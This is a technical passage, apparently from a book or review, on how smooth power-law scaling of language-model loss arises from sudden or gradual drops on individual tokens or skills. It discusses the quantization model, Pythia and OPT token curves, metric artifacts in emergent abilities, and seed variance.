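The limited number of subtasks may account for some of the rest. The theory assumes an endless list, in which the share of inputs beyond subtask $n$ is proportional to $n^{-0.4}$. With 500 subtasks, this share reaches zero at $n = 500$, so it is roughly proportional to $n^{-0.4} - 500^{-0.4}$ and falls faster. The slope corresponds to an exponent of 0.51 around the tenth subtask and 0.67 around the fiftieth, instead of 0.4. Dividing by 1.134 gives step exponents of 0.45 and 0.59. The correction is large enough to matter, but its size depends on which part of the curve one fits. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024),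 in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, found the same kind of deviation in a simulation of an idealised model. Even with 50,000 skills, the loss fell faster than the formula for an endless list predicts when $a$ was 0.1.

On the data axis, the measured exponents were well above $a/(a+1)$ when $a$ was small. Michaud and colleagues think this may be a result of early stopping. They recorded each network's performance when its mean test loss was lowest, before it had learned some subtasks that it would learn with further training. When they included the subtasks learned later, the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as $D^{1/(a+1)}$, as predicted. The rule that a subtask needs a minimum number of examples therefore seems to hold, even though the exponent of the mean loss differs from the prediction. The mean loss alone could not have shown this. Confirming the explanation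 would require repeating the experiment with regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training set, and checking that the exponent of the loss moves to the predicted value.

On the parameter axis, the exponent should equal $a$, but it came out lower than $a$ when $a$ was small and higher when $a$ was large. Michaud and colleagues suggest that network size affects both how much the network can hold and how well training works. The results were also noisier than on the data axis, possibly because the random starting point influences which subtasks a network learns. The data experiments avoided this source of noise because they all used the same random seed and network size.

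### A model with an exact solution

Michaud and colleagues observed the sudden drops but did not derive them, and they assumed the link between frequency and learning time. Nam and colleagues derived both in a much simpler model of the same dataset.

Their model starts with the solution to every subtask, or skill, already built in. The function $g_k$ gives the correct answer, as $+1$ or $-1$, on inputs that belong to subtask $k$, and 0 on all other inputs. The model's output is

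$$f = \sum_k u_k v_k\,g_k,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. The product $s_k = u_k v_k$ is the strength of skill $k$. It starts near 0 and should reach 1. Nam and colleagues use squared error instead of cross-entropy because it makes the mathematics tractable, so the loss on subtask $k$ is $\tfrac12(1-s_k)^2$. They use a product of two parameters to imitate a network with two layers.

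If $u_k$ and $v_k$ start at the same small value and training proceeds in very small steps, then

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt} = 2\eta\,p_k\,s_k(1-s_k), \qquad s_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{s_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k t}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. The gradient for $u_k$ is proportional to $v_k$, and the other way round, so while both are tiny neither can grow quickly. As one grows, the other speeds up. The growth slows again near $s_k = 1$ because hardly any error is left to correct.

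The frequency $p_k$ appears only as a multiplier of time. Except for this scaling of time, skills that start at the same strength follow the same curve, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to start improving and to finish. This gives the $1/p_k$ rule that Michaud and colleagues assumed. The lower the starting strength, the more sudden the drop. Completing 90% of the improvement in loss takes 1.9 times as long as completing 10% if the skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, and 1.3 times as long if it starts at a millionth. For an exponential decay the ratio is 22.

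The same formula explains why the total is smooth. With $a = 0.4$, skill 2 takes 2.6 times as long to learn as skill 1, so with a starting strength of a thousandth, the first drop is nearly over before the second begins. But skill 11 takes only 1.14 times as long as skill 10, so further down the list many skills are improving at any moment and their drops overlap.

The exponents for parameters, data and steps are the same as in the quantization model. Nam and colleagues also derive an exponent for compute, defined as parameters times training time. For a given amount of compute, it is best to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill the model has room for, and the loss then falls with exponent $a/(a+2)$. If $a = 0.4$ and compute increases tenfold, the model should have 2.6 times the parameters and train for 3.8 times as long, and its loss would fall to 68% of its previous value.

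In an appendix, Nam and colleagues replace the product $u_k v_k$ with a single parameter. Each skill then starts to improve immediately and approaches its final strength exponentially, but all the scaling exponents stay the same. For scaling with training steps, the derivation only requires that the loss on a skill depend on $p_k$ multiplied by time, which is true of both exponential and sigmoid curves. So even an exact match between predicted and measured exponents would not show that the parts improve suddenly.

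### Predicting when real networks learn

A real network has to learn the functions $g_k$, which takes extra time, data and neurons. Nam and colleagues account for this with one adjustable constant per axis. They set each constant by training two-layer networks on a single skill, then used the constants to predict the results for five skills. In these experiments $a$ was 0.6, so the most common skill appeared 13 times as often as the rarest. Each skill depended on 3 of 32 task bits.

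Measured in training steps, the network learned the single skill about 22 times more slowly than the idealised model. With that one correction, the formula predicted roughly when each of the five skills would begin to improve. But the real networks took longer to finish learning than the formula predicted. Several neurons contribute to each skill, and each follows an approximate sigmoid at its own speed, so the slowest ones add a long tail. The curve for a single skill is therefore a sum of several smaller curves, which complicates the idea that a subtask is the smallest unit of learning, even on data designed to have indivisible subtasks.

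On the data axis, the constant was 800 examples per skill. According to the formula, a skill with 400 examples should reach 29% of its full strength. Real networks did worse than this with few examples and improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise among the many examples of common ones. In their model, skills can't interfere with each other this way.

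For network size, the constant was four neurons per skill. A network with ten hidden neurons should therefore learn the two most common skills fully, reach half strength on the third and learn nothing of the other two. Most of the ten runs that Nam and colleagues list came close to this, though the third skill was usually stronger than predicted, at 0.52 to 0.92 in nine runs. But one network learned the fourth skill instead of the third, and another failed to learn the second. These small networks usually, but not always, followed the fixed order of the quantization model.

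Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, on five skills with $a = 0.9$. The time each skill took to reach 5% of its full strength was proportional to $k^{1.9}$, which again matches the $1/p_k$ rule. Michaud and colleagues had found a weaker dependence on frequency, but they timed the end of each drop rather than its beginning and used a hundred times as many subtasks, so the two measurements aren't directly comparable.

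The predictions work because the skills are nearly independent. Nam and colleagues suggest that this is because the frequencies are widely spaced, so the network mostly finishes learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next. They have not proved this. The frequencies are far apart with five skills, but with hundreds, many skills would be improving at the same time and could interfere with each other more.

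### Problems that differ in difficulty

All the subtasks in sparse parity are equally hard, so only their frequencies can spread out the drops. Wang and colleagues instead used problems that differ in difficulty. Their task, Mano, is arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, $7 \times 5 - 4 = 31$, so the answer is 8. The expressions combine addition, subtraction and multiplication and have lengths from 1 to 10. Longer expressions need more intermediate steps.

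Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 51.2 million expressions, showing it each one once. They computed the loss only on the answer, a single token with 23 possible values. A network that guesses has a loss of about 4.5 bits, and one that has learned the rule can reach zero. The loss curves are therefore much cleaner than those for ordinary text, where the lowest possible loss on a token is unknown.

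In one condition, all ten lengths were equally common. The network learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last, and the loss on most individual answers went from high to nearly zero in one fairly short drop. The average loss fell almost in a straight line for most of training, which means the network learned about the same number of answers in each stretch. There was no clear power law, so sudden drops alone do not produce one, as the theory also implies.

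The shape of the average loss curve depends on how common each level of difficulty is and on how much longer the harder levels take to learn. Even with equal numbers of each length, the curve would not have been a straight line if each extra unit of length had doubled the time needed. The loss would have fallen quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In ordinary text, a token might be learned late because the skill it needs is rare or because that skill is hard, and we can't tell which from the time of the drop alone.

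In the other condition, expressions of length $L$ had a frequency proportional to $L^{-2}$, so about 65% had length 1 and 0.6% had length 10. The network again learned the lengths in order. Wang and colleagues do not report a power-law fit or an exponent for the total loss in this condition, so the result doesn't show that a power law in difficulty leads to a power law in loss. They also changed the frequencies in both the training and test sets. Changing the test set alters the average loss even if the network learns as before, because short expressions count for more. Testing both networks on the same mix of lengths would separate the two effects.

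To split the total into per-token parts, Wang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the loss curve of each answer token in the test set. The centre of the fitted drop is the token's learning time. The token's learning pulse is the rate at which its loss falls, plotted against training steps. This curve is a bump that peaks at the learning time. The researchers then asked whether early and late pulses have the same shape. If they do, the total would depend mainly on the learning-time spectrum, the distribution of learning times across all tokens.

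Wang and colleagues grouped the tokens by learning time, averaged the pulses in each group and shifted the averages so that their peaks lined up. They compared the shapes using singular value decomposition, which expresses a set of curves as combinations of a few basic patterns, or modes, ordered by how much of the curves each explains. When all lengths were equally common, the first mode accounted for 86.3% of the total squared size of the pulses, and the first two together for 94.8%. They conclude that the pulses are nearly identical apart from their timing.

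The 86.3% is weaker evidence than it may appear, because any two pulses with the same centre have a lot in common. If there were only two pulses, both bell curves with the same centre and equal squared size, the first mode would still account for 84% even if one were four times as wide as the other. Noise could also lower the figure by making similar pulses look different. The fitted parameters are more informative. Neither the sharpness nor the size of the drops had a strong trend with learning time.

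In Nam and colleagues' model, by contrast, a skill that takes ten times as long to learn also has a pulse ten times as wide. The two results are compatible because pulse width in that model depends on how rare a skill is, and every length was equally common in this condition. The $L^{-2}$ condition would be a better test. Wang and colleagues describe its pulses as similar too, but give no singular values for them.

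They also rebuilt the rate at which the average loss fell by placing a copy of the average pulse at each token's learning time and adding up the copies. The result closely followed the true rate in both conditions, although it was somewhat smoother. So for this task, knowing when each answer is learned is almost enough to reproduce the total curve. But the learning times came from fits to the same loss curves, so the reconstruction describes the curve rather than predicting it.

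## Recording loss curves for single tokens

In the experiments on synthetic data, the experimenters knew the subtask or length of each answer. Ordinary text has no such labels, so researchers start with single token instances and work out later which skills are needed to predict them. They record the loss on every token of a test text at every point along the scale axis. This gives a table with a row for each token instance and a column for each model or checkpoint (a copy of the network's parameters saved during training). Each row is a component curve, and the average of a column is the aggregate loss at that point.

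### Choices that shape the measurement

The test text must be the same in every column, and so must the amount of context for each token, because predicting "Paris" from the previous 2,000 tokens is a different problem from predicting it from the previous 20. The text should also not appear in the training data. Otherwise, the loss might fall only because the network memorised the passage.

Scoring a large test set takes little compute. Scoring 10 million tokens at 154 checkpoints of a network trained on 300 billion tokens means processing 1.54 billion tokens. Scoring a token takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so this adds about 0.2% to the compute of the training run. A small test set misses rare patterns. A pattern that occurs once per million tokens turns up about ten times in 10 million tokens and probably not at all in 100,000.

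All the models need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "sunflower" whole and another splits it in two, the second model has two losses where the first has one, and they can't share a row of the table. This usually rules out comparing models from different companies. The training data should match too. If a larger model also saw more chemistry than a smaller one, its lower loss on chemical terms might come from the data but look like an effect of size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, avoided both problems by training more than 30 models from scratch with one corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture. An option that requires no new training is to use a public family such as Pythia, for which EleutherAI released the training data and 154 checkpoints of each model.

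The spacing of checkpoints limits how sharp a drop in loss anyone can see. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lists Pythia's checkpoints at the start of training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The last doubling of training time therefore contains about 70 checkpoints, but there are none between steps 1,000 and 2,000. If a token's loss fell steadily between those two steps, it would look as if it had dropped all at once. This gap matters because the same paper found that the models begin to give non-random answers to test questions at around step 1,000.

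Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, instead steadily increased the gap between checkpoints, from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million-step run. This gave 222 checkpoints per run, about seven of them between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Adding a checkpoint requires only storage and scoring time, whereas each additional point on the parameter axis requires a whole training run, so the spacing there is much coarser.

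Checkpoints from one run can't stand in for models trained on less data. Developers usually reduce the step size over the course of a run, and the network reaches its best loss only once the steps are small. A curve drawn from intermediate checkpoints therefore mixes the effect of more data with the effect of smaller steps. If the smaller steps lower the loss on many tokens at once, those tokens could also appear to share a learning time. When Du and colleagues compared different amounts of training data, they trained 28 smaller models separately, each with its own step-size schedule, although intermediate checkpoints would have taken far less compute.

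Repeating everything with other random seeds takes more compute than any other choice. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Ten seeds take ten times as much compute as one, but with only one seed a researcher can't tell whether a pattern in a token's loss curve comes from the token or from the random choices in that run.

### The losses of the Pythia models

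In 2023, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens from the test portion of The Pile, a large collection of English documents. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters that represent the vocabulary. All seven had trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile.

The mean loss of the first six models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so ten times as many parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.83. The exponent is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The largest model did not fit the curve, for reasons that are unclear, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the fit.

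Losses near zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size, but these tokens added almost nothing to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, depending on model size. For example, if 60 of 100 tokens have a loss of 0.05 bits, 25 a loss of 3 bits and 15 a loss of 8 bits, the mean is 1.98 bits. The 60 easy tokens account for 1.5% of it and the 15 hard ones for 61%. A better model would not necessarily improve most on the hard tokens, though, because some of their loss may be irreducible entropy.

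In multitask sparse parity, losses cluster around two values, one for subtasks the network has learned and one for those it hasn't. The Pythia losses didn't have these two peaks. This rules out the simplest version of the quantization model for language, in which all tokens share one loss before their quanta are learned and another afterwards. Sudden drops are still possible, since the starting and final losses differ between tokens in real text. Michaud and colleagues left a detailed comparison with theory to future work and examined the loss curves of single tokens.

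### One drop or several

On some tokens the loss fell abruptly between one model size and the next. More typically it improved at several sizes.

Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics to describe how the loss curves of tokens differ. Biologists call a trait monogenic if a single gene determines it, as with cystic fibrosis, and polygenic if many genes contribute to it. Predicting a monogenic token depends on a single quantum, so its loss should drop once, at the scale where the network acquires that quantum. Predicting a polygenic token depends on several quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little at a different scale. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a token might depend on two quanta or on fifty. On this reading, most tokens in The Pile are polygenic.

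The derivation of the power law assumed that every token was monogenic. Tokens that depend on several quanta violate this assumption, and how much that matters depends on how the quanta combine. If each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount regardless of what else the network has learned, the total reduction is still a sum of one contribution per quantum, and the derivation needs little change. If the loss on a token falls only when several quanta are all present, just as computing the parity of three bits requires all three, the contributions can't be separated.

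An abrupt curve is also weak evidence that a token is monogenic. Each of the seven Pythia models is on average 2.6 times the size of the one before it, so two quanta acquired between the same two sizes would produce a single drop. Michaud and colleagues similarly note that a whole task could improve suddenly either because it depends on one quantum or because it depends on several that are close together in the order of learning.

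They also warn that using the two terms assumes the hypothesis is true. A token's loss could improve gradually because learning is gradual, with no quanta involved, or because larger networks solve the problem differently from smaller ones instead of adding new skills to the old. Calling the token polygenic assumes that neither explanation is correct.

Random differences between training runs can also look like abrupt drops in loss. Michaud and colleagues had one run per model size and searched many curves for extreme examples. Suppose that each run adds normally distributed noise to the loss on each token, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 bits, and that 10 million tokens do not improve at all from one model to the next. About 110 of them would still appear to drop by 3 bits or more, and a search for abrupt drops would find these first. A second pair of runs would solve most of the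 problem, since the chance that any of the 10 million tokens showed a spurious drop of that size in both pairs is about 1 in 800.

### Tokens that improve, stall or get worse

The year before, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, had followed tokens through the training of much larger networks. They used intermediate checkpoints of six of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All six had the same tokenizer and training data, but the batch sizes and the number of steps differed.

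Xia and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8, or 3 bits, corresponds to a choice between eight equally likely tokens. For each token, they divided the perplexity at every checkpoint by its value at a starting checkpoint and fitted a straight line to the result. They classified a token as still being learned if the line sloped significantly downward, as being forgotten if it sloped significantly upward, and as stagnated if there was no significant slope and the first and last values were within 5% of the average (about 0.07 bits).

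These criteria are crude. A straight-line fit doesn't show whether the loss fell suddenly or gradually. The ratio also treats rises and falls unequally, because a one-bit rise in loss doubles the perplexity, while a one-bit fall only halves it. About 40% of tokens fitted none of the three descriptions, mostly because their curves went up and down too much.

Each group was nevertheless large. The stagnated tokens were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. Tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model stagnated after the first tenth of training generally stagnated in the larger models too. But the smaller models were still improving on many tokens on which the 175-billion-parameter model had stopped improving.

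Xia and colleagues selected tokens whose perplexity rose during training in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and tracked them in larger models, where the perplexity rose and then fell. The smaller model had apparently gone through only part of this pattern. Because they chose the tokens in one model and checked them in others, chance fluctuations in the first model can't explain the result. They couldn't tell from the tokens' contexts what the tokens had in common, and they don't explain the rise and fall.

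When Xia and colleagues plotted the curves against the model's overall perplexity instead of its training compute, those for different model sizes largely overlapped. A small model late in training and a large model early in training tend to have made progress on the same tokens if their aggregate loss is the same. This supports the idea that models learn in a common order. The overlap also includes tokens whose loss gets worse, which goes beyond what the quantization model requires.

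Xia and colleagues report no sudden changes in anything they examined, but they examined averages over groups of tokens, which can hide sudden drops in the loss of individual tokens. Two models with equal perplexity can still differ. Xia and colleagues generated text by subtracting the next-token probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter model from those of the 125-million-parameter model, which selects continuations that are more probable under the small model. The passages were grammatical but made little sense, and larger models gave them lower probability than smaller ones did. Early in training, the probability of such passages had risen in the larger models too, before it fell.

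### How well the curves repeat

The OPT checkpoints came from one run per size, so they could not show how much of a token's curve was due to chance. Chang and colleagues trained a network with 124 million parameters, the size of a small GPT-2 model, five times, each with a different seed and a different shuffle of the data. Each run went through the 5.1 billion training tokens about six times. They tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens, ten from each of 100,000 short passages.

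The loss on many tokens dropped or rose suddenly, often at about the same point in all five runs. To measure how similar a token's curves were across runs, Chang and colleagues smoothed each curve with 25 straight segments and computed the distance between curves. For the median token, the curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

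Two curves can be close just because they end at the same level, which makes that figure less conclusive than it seems. A token that is always hard to predict, for example, will have similar curves in every run. The correlations between runs are more specific: 0.98 for a token's final loss, 0.84 for when the network learned it, 0.79 for how much the network forgot it along the way and 0.65 for how much its loss fluctuated late in training. The time of learning is therefore consistent between runs, though less so than the final loss.

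Chang and colleagues defined a token's learning time as the step at which its smoothed loss first passed halfway from chance to its lowest value. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance is 15.6 bits. If a token makes up 1% of all text and its loss eventually falls to 2 bits, the halfway point is 8.8 bits. A network that ignores the context and predicts the token from its frequency alone already has a loss of 6.6 bits. The learning time of such a token therefore marks when the network learned its frequency, perhaps long before it learned anything about the sentence. This probably partly explains why token frequency alone accounted for 76% of the variation in learning times. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a sigmoid and taking the centre of the main drop.

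The measure can also count tokens as learned early when the networks never really learned them. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that seemed to be among the earliest learned even though the preceding words made them very unlikely. On almost all of them, the networks never did more than 5% better than chance. The loss on these tokens reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps and then rose.

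Some rises in loss were temporary. Among 269 tokens with a lot of forgetting but a very low final loss, 92% had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A single-drop model can't describe these curves. Wang and colleagues also found noisy curves that did not always decrease, and they allowed the fitted loss to rise as well as fall.

Each of the five runs saw its training text in a different order, so if a token's loss falls at the same stage in all of them, the cause can't be a particular passage that the network had just seen. Chang and colleagues infer that the network has to reach a certain state before it can learn some things. Wang and colleagues compared three runs of a larger network and found similar timing for the same tokens, though the curves they show are selected examples. Neither comparison covers the parameter axis, where confirming a drop between two sizes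 would take several runs at each size.

### When the metric makes the jump

Sudden improvement became a prominent topic after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most such cases result from the researcher's choice of metric.

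Their argument starts from a per-token loss that falls smoothly with the number of parameters. If the loss is $\ell$ bits, the probability of getting one token right is about $2^{-\ell}$. A task that counts an answer as correct only if all $m$ of its tokens are right then has a success rate of

$$\left(2^{-\ell}\right)^m = 2^{-m\ell},$$

provided that the tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is only an approximation. Suppose that answers have five tokens and that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size:

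| Relative size | Loss per token (bits) | Each token right | Wrong tokens per answer | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 3.8 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 71% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 84% | 0.8 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 92% | 0.4 | 65% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, whereas the last column stays near zero for the two smallest models and then climbs. A small test exaggerates this contrast. With 20 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would about half the time, so both would seem to lack the ability. With 10,000 questions, they would get about 10 and 310 right.

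Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply for long answers, but the number of token edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined the reported cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, and found that more than 92% involved just two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option comes first. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those metrics. In a more direct test, they rescored the same tasks with a continuous metric, and the jumps disappeared for Google's LaMDA models.

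Token curves avoid this distortion only if they plot loss rather than the token's probability. A loss that falls in equal steps from 10 bits to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 corresponds to probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%, which look like a sudden late improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues also assume that per-token loss falls smoothly. They have good evidence that it does on average over many tokens, and the token curves are meant to test whether it also does for single tokens.

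Several replies accept the argument in part. Du and colleagues plotted task scores against the training loss of their models. On two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems, performance stayed at chance level until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. They repeated the analysis for the exam questions with continuous metrics, including the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and still found the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities, can improve even if the model gets no better at identifying the correct option. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on a random option has an average score of 1.5, while a model that spreads its probability evenly has a lower and therefore better score of 0.75. The probability of the correct option averages 25% in both cases, so it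 is the more convincing evidence.

These results still show a threshold, but the improvement after it is gradual rather than a jump. Xia and colleagues similarly found that performance on six BIG-Bench tasks, which had seemed to improve suddenly with model size, rose smoothly across training checkpoints. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric explains some reported cases of sudden improvement but not all, since other studies have found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on single examples. According to the survey, it is still an open question which of these transitions reflect a change in the network's internal workings.

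### When the seed makes the jump

A jump can also come from comparing single runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of networks that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of networks that had not. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually.

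An invented example shows how this affects a scaling curve. A successful run has a loss of 0.5 bits on some token, a failed run has a loss of 6 bits, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The mean loss over many seeds falls evenly from 5.45 bits to 1.05. With one run per size, the curve has a single clean drop 57% of the time, which can come between any two adjacent sizes. In most other cases, the curve falls and rises again. A researcher with one run per size would correctly conclude that the loss on this token changes abruptly, but the size at which it seemed to change would be mostly due to chance.

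The clusters are not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, since they remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy in the addition task with the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also tested two of Alibaba's Qwen language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To imitate independent training runs with less compute, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, with 80 seeds per mixture. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model learned to answer in the required format in some runs but not others, and the losses on the correct answers again formed more than one cluster. All 80 runs of the smaller model succeeded when questions made up more than 20%, while the larger model succeeded every time at 10%. Since all the runs of each model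 shared the same lower layers, the experiment may not show how much full training runs would differ.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chang and colleagues, whose token curves were very similar from run to run. The difference may come partly from the test data. Chang and colleagues used ordinary text similar to the training data, while Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which a network can end up using a poorer method. Zhao and colleagues also found that the loss on the training text had a single, nearly symmetric peak across seeds, and they concluded that the clusters are specific to emergent tasks. But that loss is an average over a great many tokens, so it would have a single narrow peak even if the losses on thousands of tokens each fell independently into one of two clusters. Only the losses on single tokens could show whether ordinary text contains such tokens, and how many.

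The PolyPythias runs make that measurement possible without new training. Van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia models nine more times at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. Including the original runs, each size now has ten seeds, with 154 checkpoints per seed. The seed changes both the starting parameters and the contents of the training batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either or both.

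Van der Wal and colleagues have mainly studied test questions so far. Average accuracy was very similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss and unusual final accuracy. Someone who trained only one model of that size and got such a run might have attributed its unusual behavior to scale.

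## Fitting token curves and rebuilding the total

After recording loss curves for a million tokens, the next step is to reduce each curve to a few numbers and check whether those numbers can reproduce the aggregate curve. Wang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, have made the fullest attempt to do this on ordinary text. They conclude that the power law comes mainly from when tokens are learned. Their measurements support part of that conclusion, but some of the agreement they report would have appeared regardless of how the tokens' losses changed.

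### A sigmoid for each token

For ordinary text, Wang and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve as for their arithmetic task. They write the loss on token $i$ at position $x$ on the scale axis as

$$\ell_i(x) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(x-\tau_i))\bigr], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss starts on a plateau, falls by $\Delta_i$ and settles at $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the centre of the fall (in the quantization model, $\tau$ stood for a minimum number of samples). The sharpness $\lambda_i$ sets how abrupt the fall is. The loss goes from 10% to 90% of its fall over a distance of about $4.4/\lambda_i$.

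Suppose a token's loss falls from 6 bits to 2, with a learning time of 50,000 steps and a sharpness of 0.3 per thousand steps. Its loss is 5.8 bits at step 40,000, 4 bits at step 50,000 and 2.2 bits at step 60,000. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 14,600 steps.

The learning pulse is then

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{dx} \approx \Delta_i\lambda_i\,\sigma(z_i)\,[1-\sigma(z_i)], \qquad z_i = \lambda_i(x-\tau_i).$$

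The height of the pulse is $\Delta_i\lambda_i/4$, and the area under it is the size of the drop, $\Delta_i$. In the example, the pulse peaks at 0.3 bits per thousand steps and has an area of 4 bits. Wang and colleagues use the formula as a simple way to pick out the main drop from a noisy curve, and they don't claim that tokens follow it exactly.

### Adding up the pulses

The slope of the aggregate loss is the average of the token slopes, so it is approximately the average of the fitted pulses. At any point on the axis, most of the improvement comes from tokens whose learning times are nearby.

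As in the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues line up the pulses and average them, which gives a shared pulse, $g$. Let $p(\tau)$ be the learning-time spectrum. If every token had the shared pulse instead of its own, the slope of the total would be

$$-\frac{dL}{dx} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(x-\tau)\,d\tau.$$

This sum of shifted copies of $g$, each weighted by the share of tokens learned at that time, is called a convolution.

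In an invented example, 20 tokens each improve by 4 bits along an axis divided into equal intervals. In the gradual case, a token's loss falls by 2 bits in the interval that contains its learning time and by 1 bit in each of the intervals just before and after. In the sudden case, it falls by all 4 bits at once.

| Interval | Tokens learned | Fall in the mean, gradual drops (bits) | Fall in the mean, sudden drops (bits) |
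|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

In interval 3 of the gradual case, for example, the eight tokens from interval 2 lose their last bit, four tokens lose 2 bits each, and the three tokens from interval 4 lose their first bit, for a total of 19 bits, or 0.95 per token. Both columns add up to 4 bits. They differ a lot at the start, where the number of tokens learned changes quickly from one interval to the next, but from interval 4 on they differ by at most 0.05.

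The same reasoning connects the spectrum to the scaling exponent. If the share of tokens learned at $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^{-(a+1)}$, and the drops are short compared with the time that has passed, the slope of the total follows the same power law and the reducible loss falls as $x^{-a}$. For an exponent of 0.1, the network learns only about 7% fewer tokens in each doubling of training than in the one before. But each doubling takes twice as many steps as the last, so progress per step slows much more.

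### More than 110 training runs

Wang and colleagues applied the method along three axes. Most of their networks were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. They trained on a company corpus of Chinese and English text that included books, papers, mathematics, reasoning and code. They measured losses on a fixed set of held-out tokens from the same mixture.

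For the step axis, they trained one large model on hundreds of billions of tokens and recorded the token losses at successive checkpoints. The step size rose during the first tenth of training and then stayed constant. Since it never decreased, the late drops in loss can't come from smaller steps. The early part of the curve is harder to interpret because the step size was still changing.

For the data axis, they trained a model with 290 million parameters on 1 billion to 35 billion tokens. They ran 50 experiments, each with a complete training schedule, searched for good settings at each amount of data, and analysed the curve that follows the best results. For the model axis, they trained 60 variants with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens. They measured size by arithmetic per token rather than by parameter count, because a mixture-of-experts model uses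 only part of its parameters at a time. A token's "learning time" on this axis is a model size.

The two sweeps took 358 and 422 days of computing on a single A100, an Nvidia chip, but arithmetic per token increased only twelvefold across the 60 models. With the parameter exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured, that increase would cut the reducible loss by about 17%, and many different formulas could fit a curve that short.

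Each token also has few points for fitting a sigmoid, which has four adjustable parameters. Each point on the data curve took several runs to find good settings. If there were five runs per point, each token would have only ten measurements. The step axis has many checkpoints from one network, so it is the best place to study the shape of single curves.

### Agreement between the rebuilt and measured slopes

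On the step axis, the validation loss followed a power law after an initial stretch, and the average of the fitted sigmoids stayed close to the measured loss. The learning-time spectrum had a long tail that was also close to a power law. Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's pulse with the shared one, and the rebuilt slope still closely matched the measured slope. They report the same agreement on the data and model axes, as in their arithmetic task.

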